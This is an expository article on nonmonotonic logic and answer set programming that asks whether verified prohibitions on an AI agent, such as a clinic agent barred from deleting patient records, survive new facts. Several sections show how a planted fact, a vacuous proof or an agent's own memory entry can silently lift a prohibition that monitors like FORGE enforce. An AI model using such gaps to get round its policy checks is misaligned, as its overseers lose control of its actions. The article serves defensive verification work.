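# Nonmonotonic reasoning and whether verified safety properties survive knowledge updates

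## Knowledge bases that draw conclusions from missing information

Nonmonotonic reasoning is reasoning in which an added premise can remove a conclusion. Someone who knows only that Tweety is a bird will conclude that Tweety flies, but will drop that conclusion after learning that Tweety is a penguin. Logicians and computer scientists began to build formal systems for such reasoning in the 1970s because, in the logic of mathematical proof, adding a premise never removes a conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* (2001) places the field's "coming of age" in 1980, when the journal *Artificial Intelligence* devoted an issue to the new formalisms.

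A knowledge base is a finite set of facts and rules from which an agent draws conclusions. An engineer can prove that a knowledge base yields a particular conclusion, for instance that the agent must not delete a certain file. But agents keep learning, and the proof covers only the knowledge base as it was when the engineer proved the result.

### Monotonic consequence

A fact is a plain statement. A rule has the form "head ← body", and its head holds if everything in its body holds. Consequence is monotonic if whatever follows from a set A also follows from every superset of A.

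Classical logic is monotonic, meaning that if a sentence q follows from a set of premises A, it also follows from any larger set B that contains A. McCarthy's *Circumscription* (1980) explains why in terms of proofs and models. A proof from A is a sequence of sentences, each of which is a premise, an axiom, or the result of applying a rule of inference to earlier sentences. Every premise in A is also in B, so the same sequence is a proof from B. A model of A is a possible situation in which all the premises in A are true, and A entails q if q is true in every model of A. Every model of B is also a model of A, so B entails q too.

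This is very useful to a verifier, because a theorem stays proved whatever information is added. The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* points out in its section *Non-monotonic Reasoning* that rules with no negation in their bodies share this property. They lose it when their bodies include "not" in the sense described below.

### The clinic's agent

Suppose that an agent keeps the records of a clinic and clears out files from time to time. It must not delete patient records, but the clinic has no need to hold the same record twice, so duplicates are exempt. Three lines express this:

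```
record(r1)
forbidden(X) ← record(X), not exempt(X)
exempt(X) ← duplicate(X)
```

The first line is the fact that r1 is a patient record. In the rules, X stands for any item, and forbidden(X) means that deleting X is forbidden. The second line is a default rule, which applies to every record unless an exception can be derived for that record. Here the exception is exempt(X).

The word "not" expresses default negation, which means that not p is true when the agent cannot derive p. The agent cannot derive duplicate(r1) from the three lines, so it cannot derive exempt(r1) either. Therefore not exempt(r1) is true, and the agent concludes forbidden(r1). According to *Nonmonotonic Reasoning* (Brewka, Niemelä and Truszczyński, 2007), Erik Sandewall proposed this device in 1972, in rules of the form "A and unless B, therefore C".

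Nobody has compared r1 with the other files. Default negation requires only that the program be unable to derive that r1 is a duplicate, which is weaker than knowing that it isn't one. Gelfond and Lifschitz (1991), in *Classical Negation in Logic Programs and Disjunctive Databases*, added a second negation that does mean "false" to rule programs, because programs without it could not deal directly with incomplete information. The clinic's program has only default negation, so it treats a record that someone has checked and found not to be a duplicate the same as a record nobody has looked at.

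An agent that extends this treatment to every statement makes the closed-world assumption: it treats whatever it cannot derive as false. Reiter (1977), in *On Closed World Data Bases*, illustrates the assumption with a table of four teachers (a, b, c, d) and three students (A, B, C). Each of the table's four entries records that a certain teacher teaches a certain student. In classical logic, asking who does not teach student B returns no names, because no entry denies anything. Under the closed-world assumption, the answer is c and d, as an ordinary reader of the table would say. Reiter notes that the assumption presumes total knowledge of the domain. A school secretary who is unsure whether teacher a teaches student C cannot leave the pair out, because the omission would count as a denial.

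### Why designers accept the risk

One reason to base a prohibition on the absence of an entry is that the alternative requires storing many more facts. Without the closed-world assumption, someone would have to add the other eight teacher–student pairs to Reiter's table as explicit denials to get the same answers. In most domains, negative facts outnumber positive ones by far more than the two to one in that table. A clinic with 40,000 records would need 40,000 entries stating that a record is not a duplicate, and another 40,000 for each further exception.

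It is also impossible to list every exception. McCarthy's example is a rowboat, which can be used to cross a river if the oars and rowlocks are present, unbroken and fit each other. However many such conditions are listed, "anyone will still be able to think of additional requirements". McCarthy calls this the qualification problem. The solution is to state that the boat can be used unless something prevents it, and to conclude that nothing does unless the facts show otherwise.

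Classical logic can also express the clinic's rule, with "not exempt" meaning that the record is in fact not exempt. But forbidden(r1) then doesn't follow, because all three lines are also true in a situation where r1 is a record and is exempt. Consequence would be monotonic, but the rule wouldn't protect r1 until somebody proved that no exemption applied to it. A prohibition without exceptions would also be monotonic, but the clinic would have to keep its duplicates forever.

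McCarthy's (1984) *Applications of Circumscription to Formalizing Common Sense Knowledge* distinguishes several uses of default rules, which commit their authors to different things. A default may be a conjecture about what is usual, such as that a bird can fly. It may be a convention of communication, so that a customer who orders a birdcage without mentioning that the bird is a penguin cannot complain that the builder wasted money on a top. It may also be a policy, such as that a meeting will be on Wednesday unless someone explicitly decides otherwise. The convention and the policy do not depend on what most birds or most meetings do.

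The clinic's rule makes most sense as a policy that protects a record until an exemption is on file. The conclusion forbidden(r1) is then right even if r1 is a duplicate that nobody has noticed, so the usual objection that defaults are guesses and may be wrong has little force here. The clinic should worry instead about how easily the conclusion can be withdrawn.

### Answer sets

"The agent cannot derive p" sounds clear enough until rules depend on one another in a circle, so that deriving p turns on failing to derive q and the other way about. Gelfond and Lifschitz, in *The Stable Model Semantics for Logic Programming* (1988), give a definition that works for circles as well. First replace the variables by names, so that in the clinic's case r1 takes the place of X. Then guess a set M of conclusions and test the guess:

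1. Delete every rule whose body contains "not B" for some B in M.
2. Delete every "not B" from the bodies of the rules that remain.

The result is the reduct of the program. It contains no negation, so it has a single smallest set of conclusions, found by starting from the facts and applying the rules until nothing new appears. If this set is M, then M is an answer set. (The 1988 paper calls it a stable model; Lifschitz, in *From Felicitous Models to Answer Set Programming*, notes that both names are in use.) The idea is that someone who believes exactly M can discard the rules that M blocks and ignore the negative conditions that M satisfies. The beliefs support themselves if what remains yields exactly M.

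For the clinic, guess M = {record(r1), forbidden(r1)}. The only negative condition is not exempt(r1), and exempt(r1) is not in M, so the first step deletes nothing. The second step strips the condition out:

```
record(r1)
forbidden(r1) ← record(r1)
exempt(r1) ← duplicate(r1)
```

The fact gives record(r1), and the second line then gives forbidden(r1). The third line never applies, because nothing yields duplicate(r1). The result, {record(r1), forbidden(r1)}, matches the guess M, so M is an answer set.

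The guess {record(r1), exempt(r1)} fails. Because it contains exempt(r1), the first step deletes the prohibition this time. The remaining lines yield only record(r1), so nothing supports the exemption in the guess.

No other guess succeeds either. Every conclusion of a reduct is a fact or the head of a rule in the program. Since duplicate(r1) is neither, no answer set contains it, and without it exempt(r1) cannot appear. Every answer set therefore has the reduct displayed above, so {record(r1), forbidden(r1)} is the only answer set. Gelfond and Lifschitz show more generally that a program has exactly one answer set if it is locally stratified. Roughly, this means that its statements can be arranged in layers so that each default negation refers to a lower layer than the head of its rule. The clinic's program meets this condition because duplicate and exempt lie below forbidden.

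### Sceptical and credulous consequence

Two rules suffice for a program with more than one answer set:

```
p ← not q
q ← not p
```

If the clinic holds two copies of a scan, p could mean that the first copy is the original, and q that the second is. The guess {p} eliminates the second rule and reduces the first to the fact p. The outcome is {p}, which matches the guess, so {p} is an answer set. By the same steps, so is {q}. The empty guess fails because both rules become facts and the outcome is {p, q}, while the guess {p, q} fails because it eliminates both rules and the outcome is empty.

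A credulous consequence is a statement true in at least one answer set, as p and q each are here. A sceptical consequence is a statement true in every answer set, so neither p nor q qualifies, though "p or q" does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes them as what a rational reasoner may hold and what a rational reasoner must hold. A prohibition is useful only as a sceptical consequence, because if forbidden(r1) were true in one answer set and missing from another, an agent working from the second could delete the record. A safety property is therefore a statement that must be a sceptical consequence of the knowledge base. The clinic example has only one answer set, and forbidden(r1) is true in it, so forbidden(r1) is a sceptical consequence.

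Under this definition, every statement holds trivially in a program that has no answer sets. The one-rule program p ← not p is an example. If a candidate set omits p, the rule derives p, and if the set includes p, the rule is deleted and nothing supports p. A proof that a prohibition holds in every answer set is therefore uninformative without a proof that at least one answer set exists.

A conclusion that holds in every answer set can still be doubtful if it holds for different reasons in each. Add r ← p and r ← q to the two rules above, where r means that the clinic holds an original. Then r is a sceptical consequence, but its derivation in one answer set rests on a claim that the other lacks. These are known as floating conclusions. John Horty, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, accepts them where drawing conclusions is valuable relative to the harm an error would do, and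 would avoid them as that harm increases. By this standard, a floating permission to delete should worry the clinic more than a floating prohibition.

### Default logic and minimal models

Reiter's default logic, also from 1980, works on the same principle as answer sets, namely that a set of conclusions must reproduce itself. It puts the clinic's prohibition in one line:

record(X) : ¬exempt(X) / forbidden(X)

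That is, the agent concludes forbidden(X) if record(X) holds and ¬exempt(X) is consistent with everything the agent ends up concluding. The self-supporting sets of conclusions are called extensions, and the sceptical and credulous readings apply directly to them.

Another approach starts with the models of the premises. Classical entailment requires a conclusion q to be true in all of them, while preferential entailment requires q to be true only in the most preferred ones, usually those that are minimal in some respect. More conclusions follow because each has to hold in fewer models. Brewka and colleagues explain that the result is nonmonotonic because new information changes which models are preferred. If q is false in a newly preferred model, it no longer follows.

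The standard instance is McCarthy's circumscription, which prefers models in which as few things as possible satisfy a chosen predicate P. In symbols, the circumscription of P in a sentence A(P) is

A(P) ∧ ¬∃p [A(p) ∧ p < P],

where p < P means that everything satisfying p satisfies P but not conversely. In words, P meets the description A, and no strictly narrower predicate does.

Circumscription handles a case in which the closed-world assumption leads to a contradiction. Suppose the clinic knows that one of two records, r1 or r2, is a duplicate, but not which. It can prove neither duplicate(r1) nor duplicate(r2), so under the closed-world assumption both are false, which contradicts what the clinic knows. Reiter gives the counterexample in abstract form and shows that it cannot arise in a consistent database of Horn clauses, which exclude such either-or statements. Circumscribing duplicate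 instead leaves minimal models in which r1 is the only duplicate and minimal models in which r2 is. It follows that exactly one of them is a duplicate, which seems right.

The designer still has to choose which predicates to minimise, and a careless choice leaves r1 unprotected. If "not" is read classically and all predicates are minimised together, the clinic's program has two minimal models, {record(r1), forbidden(r1)} and {record(r1), exempt(r1)}, and the prohibition is true in only one of them. McCarthy calls it a mistake to suppose that nonmonotonic reasoning gives every predicate its minimum extension. The designer can protect r1 by minimising exempt and letting both forbidden and duplicate vary. Nothing is then exempt in a minimal model, so nothing is a duplicate, and the prohibition covers every record. If duplicate stays fixed, some minimal models still have r1 as a duplicate. If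 forbidden stays fixed, a model in which nothing is forbidden and r1 is exempt is still minimal, because shrinking exempt would break the rule.

### What the proof establishes

By either route, the clinic's engineer can prove that forbidden(r1) is a sceptical consequence of the knowledge base. The proof uses the fact record(r1), the default rule, and the observation that nothing in the program yields duplicate(r1). This observation is a claim about the whole knowledge base rather than one of the premises, and it can be true of a set A and false of a larger set B, as it is once the agent learns duplicate(r1). McCarthy's argument that a proof from A is already a proof from B fails at this step. Many additions leave the observation true, however. If the clinic registers a new patient's record r2, r1 is as well protected as before. The remaining question is what a safety proof for this knowledge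 base establishes about a larger one.

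## How one new fact can cancel a verified prohibition

A safety proof for one knowledge base does not by itself prove anything about a larger one. The clinic's proof shows only that forbidden(r1) is true in every answer set of the knowledge base K. Adding a fact to K produces a different program, which may have different answer sets.

Some systems assume that a new fact can change a verdict, so they never reuse one. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes FORGE, a monitor that sits between an AI agent and its tools. Before each action, FORGE evaluates the policy against the current facts about the system. The agent therefore cannot act on an outdated verdict, but a new fact may still have cancelled the prohibition by the next evaluation.

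### The clinic's program after one addition

Suppose the agent compares the clinic's files and learns that r1 is a duplicate. The program is now:

```
record(r1)
duplicate(r1)
forbidden(X) ← record(X), not exempt(X)
exempt(X) ← duplicate(X)
```

With the new fact added, the old answer set becomes {record(r1), duplicate(r1), forbidden(r1)}, which no longer passes the test. Because this set omits exempt(r1), the reduct keeps both rules, and they derive exempt(r1). The set {record(r1), duplicate(r1), exempt(r1)} passes, because its reduct drops the prohibition rule and what remains derives exactly that set. The program is still locally stratified, so this is its only answer set, and it does not contain forbidden(r1).

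The rules stayed the same, and the fact the agent learned, duplicate(r1), does not contradict the original program, which did not state that r1 was not a duplicate. A filter that rejects only contradictory facts would therefore have let it through. The clinic wants this result if r1 really is a duplicate, but the program behaves the same way if the entry is a clerical error or somebody planted it.

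Comparing policies would not reveal the loss either. *VEPA* (Nguyen, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) studies guardrails for AI agents whose rules change during deployment. It uses "regression" for cases where a new policy gets an event wrong that the old policy got right. The clinic's policy stays the same, and only the facts change.

### Exceptions, near and far

The simplest failure is an exception named in the protective rule itself. Palumbo and colleagues give an example, which reads as follows in the clinic's notation with a fact added:

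```
protectedCall(a1)
deny(X) ← protectedCall(X), not hasApproval(X)
```

The monitor blocks the call a1 until somebody adds hasApproval(a1). Anyone who reads the rule can see that this fact would lift the block, and an engineer who records that the proof relied on its absence will know to recheck the proof when it is added.

The exception can also lie at the end of a chain:

```
record(r1)
forbidden(X) ← record(X), not exempt(X)
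exempt(X) ← duplicate(X)
duplicate(X) ← copyOf(X, Y), not corrected(X)
```

The last rule counts a copy as a duplicate unless a doctor has corrected it. The fact copyOf(r1, r7) now yields duplicate(r1), which yields exempt(r1), so forbidden(r1) can no longer be derived. The prohibition mentions neither copies nor corrections, so a reviewer who reads only that rule has no reason to consider either. If the agent then learns corrected(r1), the last rule no longer applies and forbidden(r1) can be derived again.

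Longer chains allow more reversals. In *Complete Knowledge Assumption*, a section of *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, an agent learns that a resort is on the beach and infers that guests can swim there. It withdraws the inference when it learns that the resort is in an enclosed bay near a big city, and restores it when it learns that the resort is in British Columbia. A verifier that checks only the result of adding every possible fact at once can therefore miss a violation. In the clinic's program, adding copyOf(r1, r7) alone exposes r1, but adding corrected(r1) as well leaves r1 protected.

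### Competing rules

The prohibitions above can fail only because they contain a "not". In defeasible logic, one rule can defeat another that contains none. *Stable Normative Explanations* (2023) sets out the standard version, in which a theory consists of facts, rules and a superiority relation that settles conflicts between rules. In the clinic's version below, ⇒ marks a rule whose conclusion holds unless contrary evidence prevents it, and ¬ means "false":

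```
record(r1)
keep: record(X) ⇒ forbidden(X)
erase: erasureRequest(X) ⇒ ¬forbidden(X)
erase > keep
```

Once the agent learns erasureRequest(r1), both rules apply and the higher-ranking one overrides the other. The agent now concludes that deleting r1 is not forbidden, rather than merely failing to conclude that it is forbidden. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) uses this kind of logic for a learning agent and treats an explicit permission as the exception to a prohibition.

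The prohibition fails even if neither rule outranks the other, because defeasible logic then derives neither conclusion and so no longer derives forbidden(r1).

Priorities among rules often follow from a general principle, which may favour newer rules. *Logic Programs with Compiled Preferences* cites law, where state laws outrank municipal ones and newer laws outrank older ones. If a clinic ranked its rules by age, every conflicting rule that the agent learned later would outrank the original prohibition. Another common principle is that specific rules outrank general ones. Kifer's *Nonmonotonic Reasoning in FLORA-2* gives a knowledge base where elephants are grey and royal elephants are white. Clyde, a royal elephant, is therefore white, but a direct statement that Clyde is yellow cancels that conclusion.

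An engineer can at least find such conflicts before any fact triggers them. The verifier in VEPA rejects a policy if two rules with opposite decisions could both apply to some possible event. The clinic's two rules fail this test because somebody might request the erasure of a record. The policy's author therefore has to write narrower rules that never overlap, instead of stating a general prohibition and relying on a ranking to settle the exceptions.

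### A second answer set

Rival rules in an answer set program can produce alternatives instead of a winner:

```
record(r1)
forbidden(X) ← record(X), not deletable(X)
deletable(X) ← expired(X), not forbidden(X)
```

Nothing yields expired(r1) at first, so the only answer set is {record(r1), forbidden(r1)}. When the agent learns that r1 has passed its retention date, the two rules block each other, and there are two answer sets:

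- {record(r1), expired(r1), forbidden(r1)}
- {record(r1), expired(r1), deletable(r1)}

The prohibition was a sceptical consequence and is now only a credulous one. Brewka and colleagues show the same effect in default logic with Professor J, who is also a department chair. Professors normally teach and chairs normally do not, so J teaches in one extension but not in the other.

Testing can easily miss this failure, because a solver that stops at the first answer set may return the one containing forbidden(r1). The verifier has to search for an answer set without forbidden(r1) and establish that none exists.

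Giving the rules priorities can help. *Using Methods of Declarative Logic Programming for Intelligent Information Agents* surveys a scheme by Brewka and Eiter in which an order on the rules selects some answer sets as preferred. More conclusions then hold in all the preferred sets. If the clinic ranks the prohibition above the rule about expired records, the only preferred answer set is the one containing forbidden(r1).

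### Objects that the protective rule misses

The engineer may have proved something more general than forbidden(r1), namely that the agent must not delete any record. The following program has that property:

```
record(r1)
archived(r1)
forbidden(X) ← record(X), archived(X)
```

Now the clinic registers r2, which is not in the archive yet. Deleting r1 is still prohibited, and because no rule here contains a "not", no individual conclusion can ever disappear. But the general property is now false. The closed-world assumption was in the property rather than in the rules, since "any record" covered only the records the program could derive, and until then r1 was the only one.

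Heymans, Van Nieuwenborgh and Vermeir, in *Open Answer Set Programming with Guarded Programs*, discuss a rule that lists its objects by name:

ok ← work(y1), work(y2)

This rule is adequate when the system's only critical devices are y1 and y2. If the system acquires a third critical device, y3, the rule still yields ok when y3 is broken. The engineer may not know which rule to correct, because this one does not refer to critical devices. Heymans and colleagues propose requiring that every critical device works. Adding the fact critical(y3) then removes ok until work(y3) is derivable. This makes ok nonmonotonic, which is safer here because ok is a clearance, not a prohibition.

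### When no answer set remains

An addition can also leave a program without any answer set:

```
record(r1)
forbidden(X) ← record(X), not exempt(X)
flagged(X) ← disputed(X), not flagged(X)
```

The third line is a clumsy rule for flagging disputed records that have no flag yet. It does no harm until the agent learns disputed(r9). The rule then has the form p ← not p, so the program has no answer sets and forbidden(r1) holds only vacuously. A verifier that looks for an answer set without forbidden(r1) will find none and report success, although the problem came from a dispute about a different record.

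*On the Computation of Paracoherent Answer Sets* (Amendola, Dodaro and colleagues, 2017) provides algorithms for drawing conclusions from programs that have no answer sets because of circular default negation. The approach relaxes the definition of an answer set. According to *Better Paracoherent Answer Sets with Less Resources* (2019), one version agrees with the ordinary definition whenever ordinary answer sets exist, and gives a result for every program that has a classical model. The clinic could use the approach to keep r1 protected while the status of r9 is unsettled, but the engineer would still need to know that the original proof no longer establishes anything.

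A checker must therefore confirm after each addition that an answer set still exists. If the program also contains ¬, the checker must reject the answer set that contains every statement together with its negation. *Human Conditional Reasoning in Answer Set Programming* (2023) notes that this is the only answer set of a contradictory program under Gelfond and Lifschitz's 1991 definition. If the program ranks its rules, the checker must also look for a preferred answer set, because in the stricter version of Brewka and Eiter's scheme a program can have answer sets but no preferred one.

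A test from software verification detects all of these cases. *KaPilot* (2026) describes a tool that writes specifications for Rust programs. After a specification passes, the tool adds the requirement "false" and runs the verifier again. If the verifier still reports success, the specification was vacuous. For the clinic, the engineer can add a statement named `absurd` that no rule derives, and check whether it is a sceptical consequence. If it is, the proof of `forbidden(r1)` is worthless.

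The checker should report this outcome separately. Amazon's cloud service does so when it checks chatbot answers against a formal policy. It returns "IMPOSSIBLE" rather than "VALID" if the premises conflict or the policy contradicts itself, according to AWS's *Validate your Automated Reasoning policy test results*. The debugger in *Debugging Non-Ground ASP Programs* (2018) locates the fault by finding minimal sets of rules that are enough to rule out every answer set.

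A property can be vacuous even when the program has answer sets. "The agent must not delete any archived X-ray" is true if the archive holds no X-rays. *ESBMC-PLC* (2026) reports a check for vacuous properties in industrial control programs, which tests whether the conditions a property refers to can ever arise. Of 207 properties, 2 were vacuous, one of them because a pump in the program never ran. Commercial model checkers routinely include such tests, according to *Bounded Loops* (2026), but the hand-written checks in the software around AI agents have no equivalent.

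### Constraints and derived prohibitions

Faced with all these failures, an engineer might prefer a property that no addition can break. An integrity constraint, which is a rule without a head, provides one. Its body must not be true in any answer set. The last line of this program is a constraint under which no record is both protected and deletable:

```
record(r1)
protected(X) ← record(X), not exempt(X)
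exempt(X) ← duplicate(X)
deletable(X) ← exempt(X)
← protected(X), deletable(X)
```

Every answer set satisfies every rule of its program. So the property holds in all answer sets as long as the constraint stays in the program, whatever facts or rules the agent adds, and the engineer needs to prove it only once.

But if the agent learns duplicate(r1), the only answer set is {record(r1), duplicate(r1), exempt(r1), deletable(r1)}. It satisfies the constraint because protected(r1) is missing, and the agent can delete r1 without violating the verified property. A constraint only eliminates answer sets and derives nothing, so it cannot restore protected(r1). The second line is what protects r1, and a new fact can cancel its conclusion just as one cancelled forbidden(r1).

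The engineer could demand protection outright with a stronger constraint:

← record(X), not protected(X)

With this constraint, no answer set can contain an unprotected record. But the constraint also removes the exemption for duplicates that the clinic wanted, and it does not protect r1 by itself. When the agent learns duplicate(r1), the constraint eliminates the only candidate answer set, so the property holds vacuously. Such a constraint is useful as an alarm if some component outside the program responds to the absence of answer sets by refusing the new fact or stopping all deletions.

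## When adding an already derived conclusion is harmless

The agent could not have derived any of the facts that cancelled prohibitions in the clinic's programs. But agents also store their own conclusions, for example in a log or long-term memory. In some formal systems, adding a conclusion that has already been derived provably does not change what else can be derived. This does not hold in general for answer set programs, so an agent can lose a prohibition by storing a conclusion it had already derived.

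### Two weaker forms of monotonicity

In 1985 Dov Gabbay asked what a relation between premises and conclusions must satisfy to count as a logic if it is not monotonic. Kraus, Lehmann and Magidor (1990), in *Nonmonotonic Reasoning, Preferential Models and Cumulative Logics*, built on Gabbay's answer. They write α |∼ β for "if α, normally β", meaning that a reasoner whose information is α will conclude β. Gabbay required that α |∼ α, and added two rules:

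- Cut: if α |∼ β and α ∧ β |∼ γ, then α |∼ γ.
- Cautious monotony: if α |∼ β and α |∼ γ, then α ∧ β |∼ γ.

Suppose α |∼ β. Cautious monotony ensures that every consequence of α still follows after β is added to the premises, and cut ensures that adding β produces no new consequences. A relation that satisfies both rules is cumulative, so α and α ∧ β have exactly the same consequences.

Kraus and colleagues defend cautious monotony with an example about a horse race. Someone who expects rain tonight and expects Fireball to win tomorrow should still expect Fireball to win if it does rain. Abrantes and Pereira (2014) note in *Properties of Stable Model Semantics Extensions* that cumulativity also has a practical benefit, because it lets programmers use tabling, which speeds up a program by storing and reusing results.

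Some sensible-looking ways of drawing conclusions are not cumulative. Suppose a clinic concludes something about an X-ray whenever it is true of more than 70% of its X-rays. Of 100 X-rays, 75 are old and 75 are digitised, but only 50 are both. The clinic concludes that an X-ray is old and that it is digitised. Once it adds "old" to the premises, it can no longer conclude "digitised", because only 50 of the 75 old X-rays, or 67%, are digitised. Kraus and colleagues point out that this kind of threshold also violates cut.

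They also propose a stronger rule, rational monotony. With |≁ for "does not conclude", it can be put like this:

- Rational monotony: if α |∼ γ and α |≁ ¬β, then α ∧ β |∼ γ.

Rational monotony requires only that the reasoner has not concluded that β is false, even if it has not concluded β either. A consistent reasoner that has concluded β has not concluded ¬β, so most instances of cautious monotony follow from rational monotony, as Lehmann and Magidor (1992) observe in *What does a conditional knowledge base entail?* A counterexample to cautious monotony is therefore usually a counterexample to rational monotony too.

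Neither cautious monotony nor rational monotony would have protected r1 from the fact duplicate(r1). Before the agent learned this fact, "not duplicate(r1)" was true in the only answer set, so the agent had in effect concluded the opposite. The same holds for every fact that a program with a single answer set does not yield. For such a program, rational monotony covers no more facts than cautious monotony. It covers more only when a reasoner leaves some questions open. *Monotonicity and Persistence in Preferential Logics* (Engelfriet, 1998) distinguishes both rules from the persistence of conclusions under any addition.

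### Why preferred models give these guarantees

Preferential entailment satisfies cautious monotony under one condition, which Kraus and colleagues call smoothness. Every state in which α is true must either be a most preferred α-state or have a most preferred α-state that is preferred to it.

Suppose α |∼ β, so that β is true in all the most preferred α-states. Take any most preferred state t of α ∧ β. If t were not also a most preferred α-state, then by smoothness some most preferred α-state s would be preferred to t. But β is true in s, so s would be an α ∧ β-state preferred to t, contradicting the choice of t. So adding β introduces no new most preferred states, and every conclusion from α also follows from α ∧ β.

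Smoothness holds if there are finitely many states and the preference is a strict partial order, but it can fail when there are infinitely many states. Lehmann and Magidor describe an endless chain of ever more preferred states in which p is true only in the least preferred one. With no premises, no state is most preferred, so everything follows vacuously, including p and a contradiction. Adding p as a premise leaves only one state, which is then the most preferred, so the contradiction no longer follows.

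Rational monotony needs the extra structure of a ranked model, where each state has a rank and one state is preferred to another exactly when its rank is lower. The most preferred α-states all share one rank. If the reasoner has not concluded ¬β, then β is true in at least one of them, so the most preferred states of α ∧ β have that same rank. They are therefore among the most preferred α-states, where γ is true. Lehmann and Magidor also prove the converse, that every preferential relation satisfying rational monotony comes from some ranked model.

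Circumscription is preferential but not ranked in general. According to Kraus and colleagues, it satisfies both cut and cautious monotony, at least when all the models are finite. Their counterexample to rational monotony also applies to the clinic. Suppose we minimise exempt and hold another predicate, flagged, fixed. With no further information, we conclude that r1 is not exempt. If we then add that r1 is exempt if and only if it is flagged, that conclusion no longer follows, because models that differ on flagged are not comparable and so one minimal model has r1 flagged and exempt. Rational monotony would preserve the conclusion, since nothing had implied that the added statement was false. We also lose the conclusion if we instead add the opposite, that r1 is either exempt or flagged but not both.

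### Is rational monotony a sound demand?

Kraus and colleagues think any rational reasoner should obey the rule. Suppose someone expects a party to be great, but would not expect this if Peter came. They argue that this person should expect Peter to stay away.

Lehmann and Magidor also argue that rational monotony helps handle irrelevant information. Suppose a clinic knows only that records are normally confidential. The rules of preferential reasoning alone do not let it conclude that records in blue folders are normally confidential, although nobody thinks the colour matters. Adding rational monotony allows that conclusion, unless the clinic has concluded that records are normally not in blue folders.

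The best-known objection comes from Stalnaker. *Robert Stalnaker's Counter-Example to Rational Monotony* (Strasser and Antonelli, 2024) sets it out step by step. In the example, someone believes that Verdi is Italian and that Bizet and Satie are French.

1. They learn that Verdi and Bizet were compatriots. Either both were Italian or both were French, and they can no longer say which. Nothing has touched Satie, so they still conclude that Satie was French.
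2. They can no longer rule out that Verdi and Satie were compatriots, because Verdi may have been French.
3. They learn that Verdi and Satie were in fact compatriots. All three now share a nationality, which could be either one, so they stop concluding that Satie was French.

The last piece of information was something they had not ruled out, and it still cost them a conclusion.

Lehmann and Magidor had already considered objections by John Pollock and others to a similar principle for "if" sentences, mainly subjunctive ones. They replied that those objections do not apply to their own theory, because its conditionals do not depend on the actual state of the world. That reply doesn't answer Stalnaker's example about the composers, because the example is about what to infer on learning something, given a fixed set of beliefs. On that reading, the rule has a counterpart among the postulates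 for belief revision.

A better reply uses ranks. After the first step, either all three composers are French or only Satie is. In a ranked model these two cases share the lowest rank, and "all three Italian" must have a higher one, because the reasoner has concluded that Satie was French. When the third step leaves only "all French" and "all Italian", "all French" has the lower rank, so the reasoner still concludes that Satie was French. This is somewhat reasonable, since "all French" overturns one of the original beliefs and "all Italian" overturns two.

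Stalnaker's reasoner does not rank cases by counting the beliefs that must be given up. "All Italian" is worse than "only Satie French" because it requires giving up the belief about Satie as well as the one about Bizet. But the reasoner sees no basis for comparing giving up the belief about Verdi with giving up those about Bizet and Satie. Lehmann and Magidor credit David Makinson with an abstract three-state model that has the same structure. The dispute is therefore about whether a rational reasoner must be able to rank any two cases. It is hard to find a mistake in the reasoning of someone who can't, so rational monotony looks more like a useful property to design into a system than a requirement on all sound reasoning.

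### The stored log

Answer set programs can violate even cautious monotony. In this program about a single file, deletion is forbidden unless the file is exempt, the agent logs every prohibition, and a logged file is exempt if nothing forbids its deletion:

```
forbidden ← not exempt
exempt ← logged, not forbidden
logged ← forbidden
```

Only exempt and forbidden appear after "not", so the reduct depends only on which of these two a guess contains:

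- With forbidden alone, the second rule goes and the first becomes a fact. The outcome is {forbidden, logged}, which passes the test if the guess also contains logged.
- With exempt alone, the first rule goes. What remains is exempt ← logged and logged ← forbidden, which derive nothing, so the guess fails.
- With both, only logged ← forbidden remains. It derives nothing, and the guess fails.
- With neither, all three rules remain and derive both, so the guess fails.

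The only answer set is {forbidden, logged}. Both statements are sceptical consequences.

Now the agent stores logged as a fact. The first guess still succeeds, and the last two still fail. But a guess with exempt alone now leaves the rule exempt ← logged and the fact logged, which together yield {exempt, logged}, a second answer set that does not contain forbidden. So forbidden is no longer a sceptical consequence, even though the agent added only a conclusion it had already derived.

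Jürgen Dix published this program in 1991 with other names for the statements, and Turner uses it to introduce the problem in *Order-Consistent Programs are Cautiously Monotonic*. Turner also notes that adding a statement as a fact preserves every answer set that contains it. Storing a sceptical consequence can therefore add answer sets but never remove them, so cut holds while cautious monotony may fail.

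In default logic, too, adding a derived conclusion as a premise can change what follows. Brewka and colleagues give an example by Makinson with two defaults: conclude A if A is consistent, and, given "A or B", conclude ¬A if ¬A is consistent. At first only the first default can apply, so A follows, and therefore "A or B". Adding "A or B" as a premise lets the second default apply without first deriving A, which creates a second extension containing ¬A. Defaults with no precondition that conclude exactly what they check for consistency do not have this problem. *Axiomatic Aspects of Default Inference* traces the failure to an added premise that triggers a default that could not apply before, and shows that cautious monotony holds where extensions are unique.

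By Turner's observation, if the enlarged program has only one answer set, that set must be the old one. The clinic's original program is locally stratified and remains so whatever facts the agent adds, so it always has exactly one answer set. The agent can therefore store its conclusions there without losing any.

Turner proves a more general guarantee, whose condition an engineer can check from the rules alone. Storing a sceptical consequence of a finite program leaves its answer sets unchanged if no statement depends negatively on itself. A statement depends negatively on itself if a path from rule heads to the statements in their bodies leads back to it through an odd number of "not"s. The stored-log program fails this test because forbidden depends on "not exempt", exempt depends on logged, and logged depends on forbidden, which forms a loop with one "not".

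A rule that merely insists on logging can do the same damage:

```
forbidden ← not deletable
deletable ← not forbidden
logged ← forbidden
logged ← not logged
```

The first two rules allow a choice between deletable and forbidden. If the agent chooses deletable, nothing yields logged, and the last rule then has the form p ← not p, which eliminates that choice. So the only answer set is {forbidden, logged}. Once logged is stored, the last rule no longer eliminates deletable, and {deletable, logged} becomes an answer set too. Abrantes and Pereira use this program, again with other names, to argue that answer sets lack cumulativity because some programs have no answer sets. Dix had held that the two defects were independent. Abrantes and Pereira's claim concerns the semantics as a whole, since this program has an answer set both before and after logged is added.

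Giving newer rules priority does not restore the guarantee. In *On Properties of Update Sequences Based on Causal Rejection*, Eiter, Fink and colleagues study sequences of programs in which a newer rule overrides an older one it contradicts. They find that cut holds and cautious monotony fails, as for ordinary answer sets.

### Agents that write to their own memory

An engineer might filter an agent's memory to admit only what the knowledge base already implies. The entry logged would pass this filter, and it is true when the agent writes it. But the agent derived it from the prohibition, and once stored, it no longer depends on the prohibition, so it can support an exemption that the prohibition used to block.

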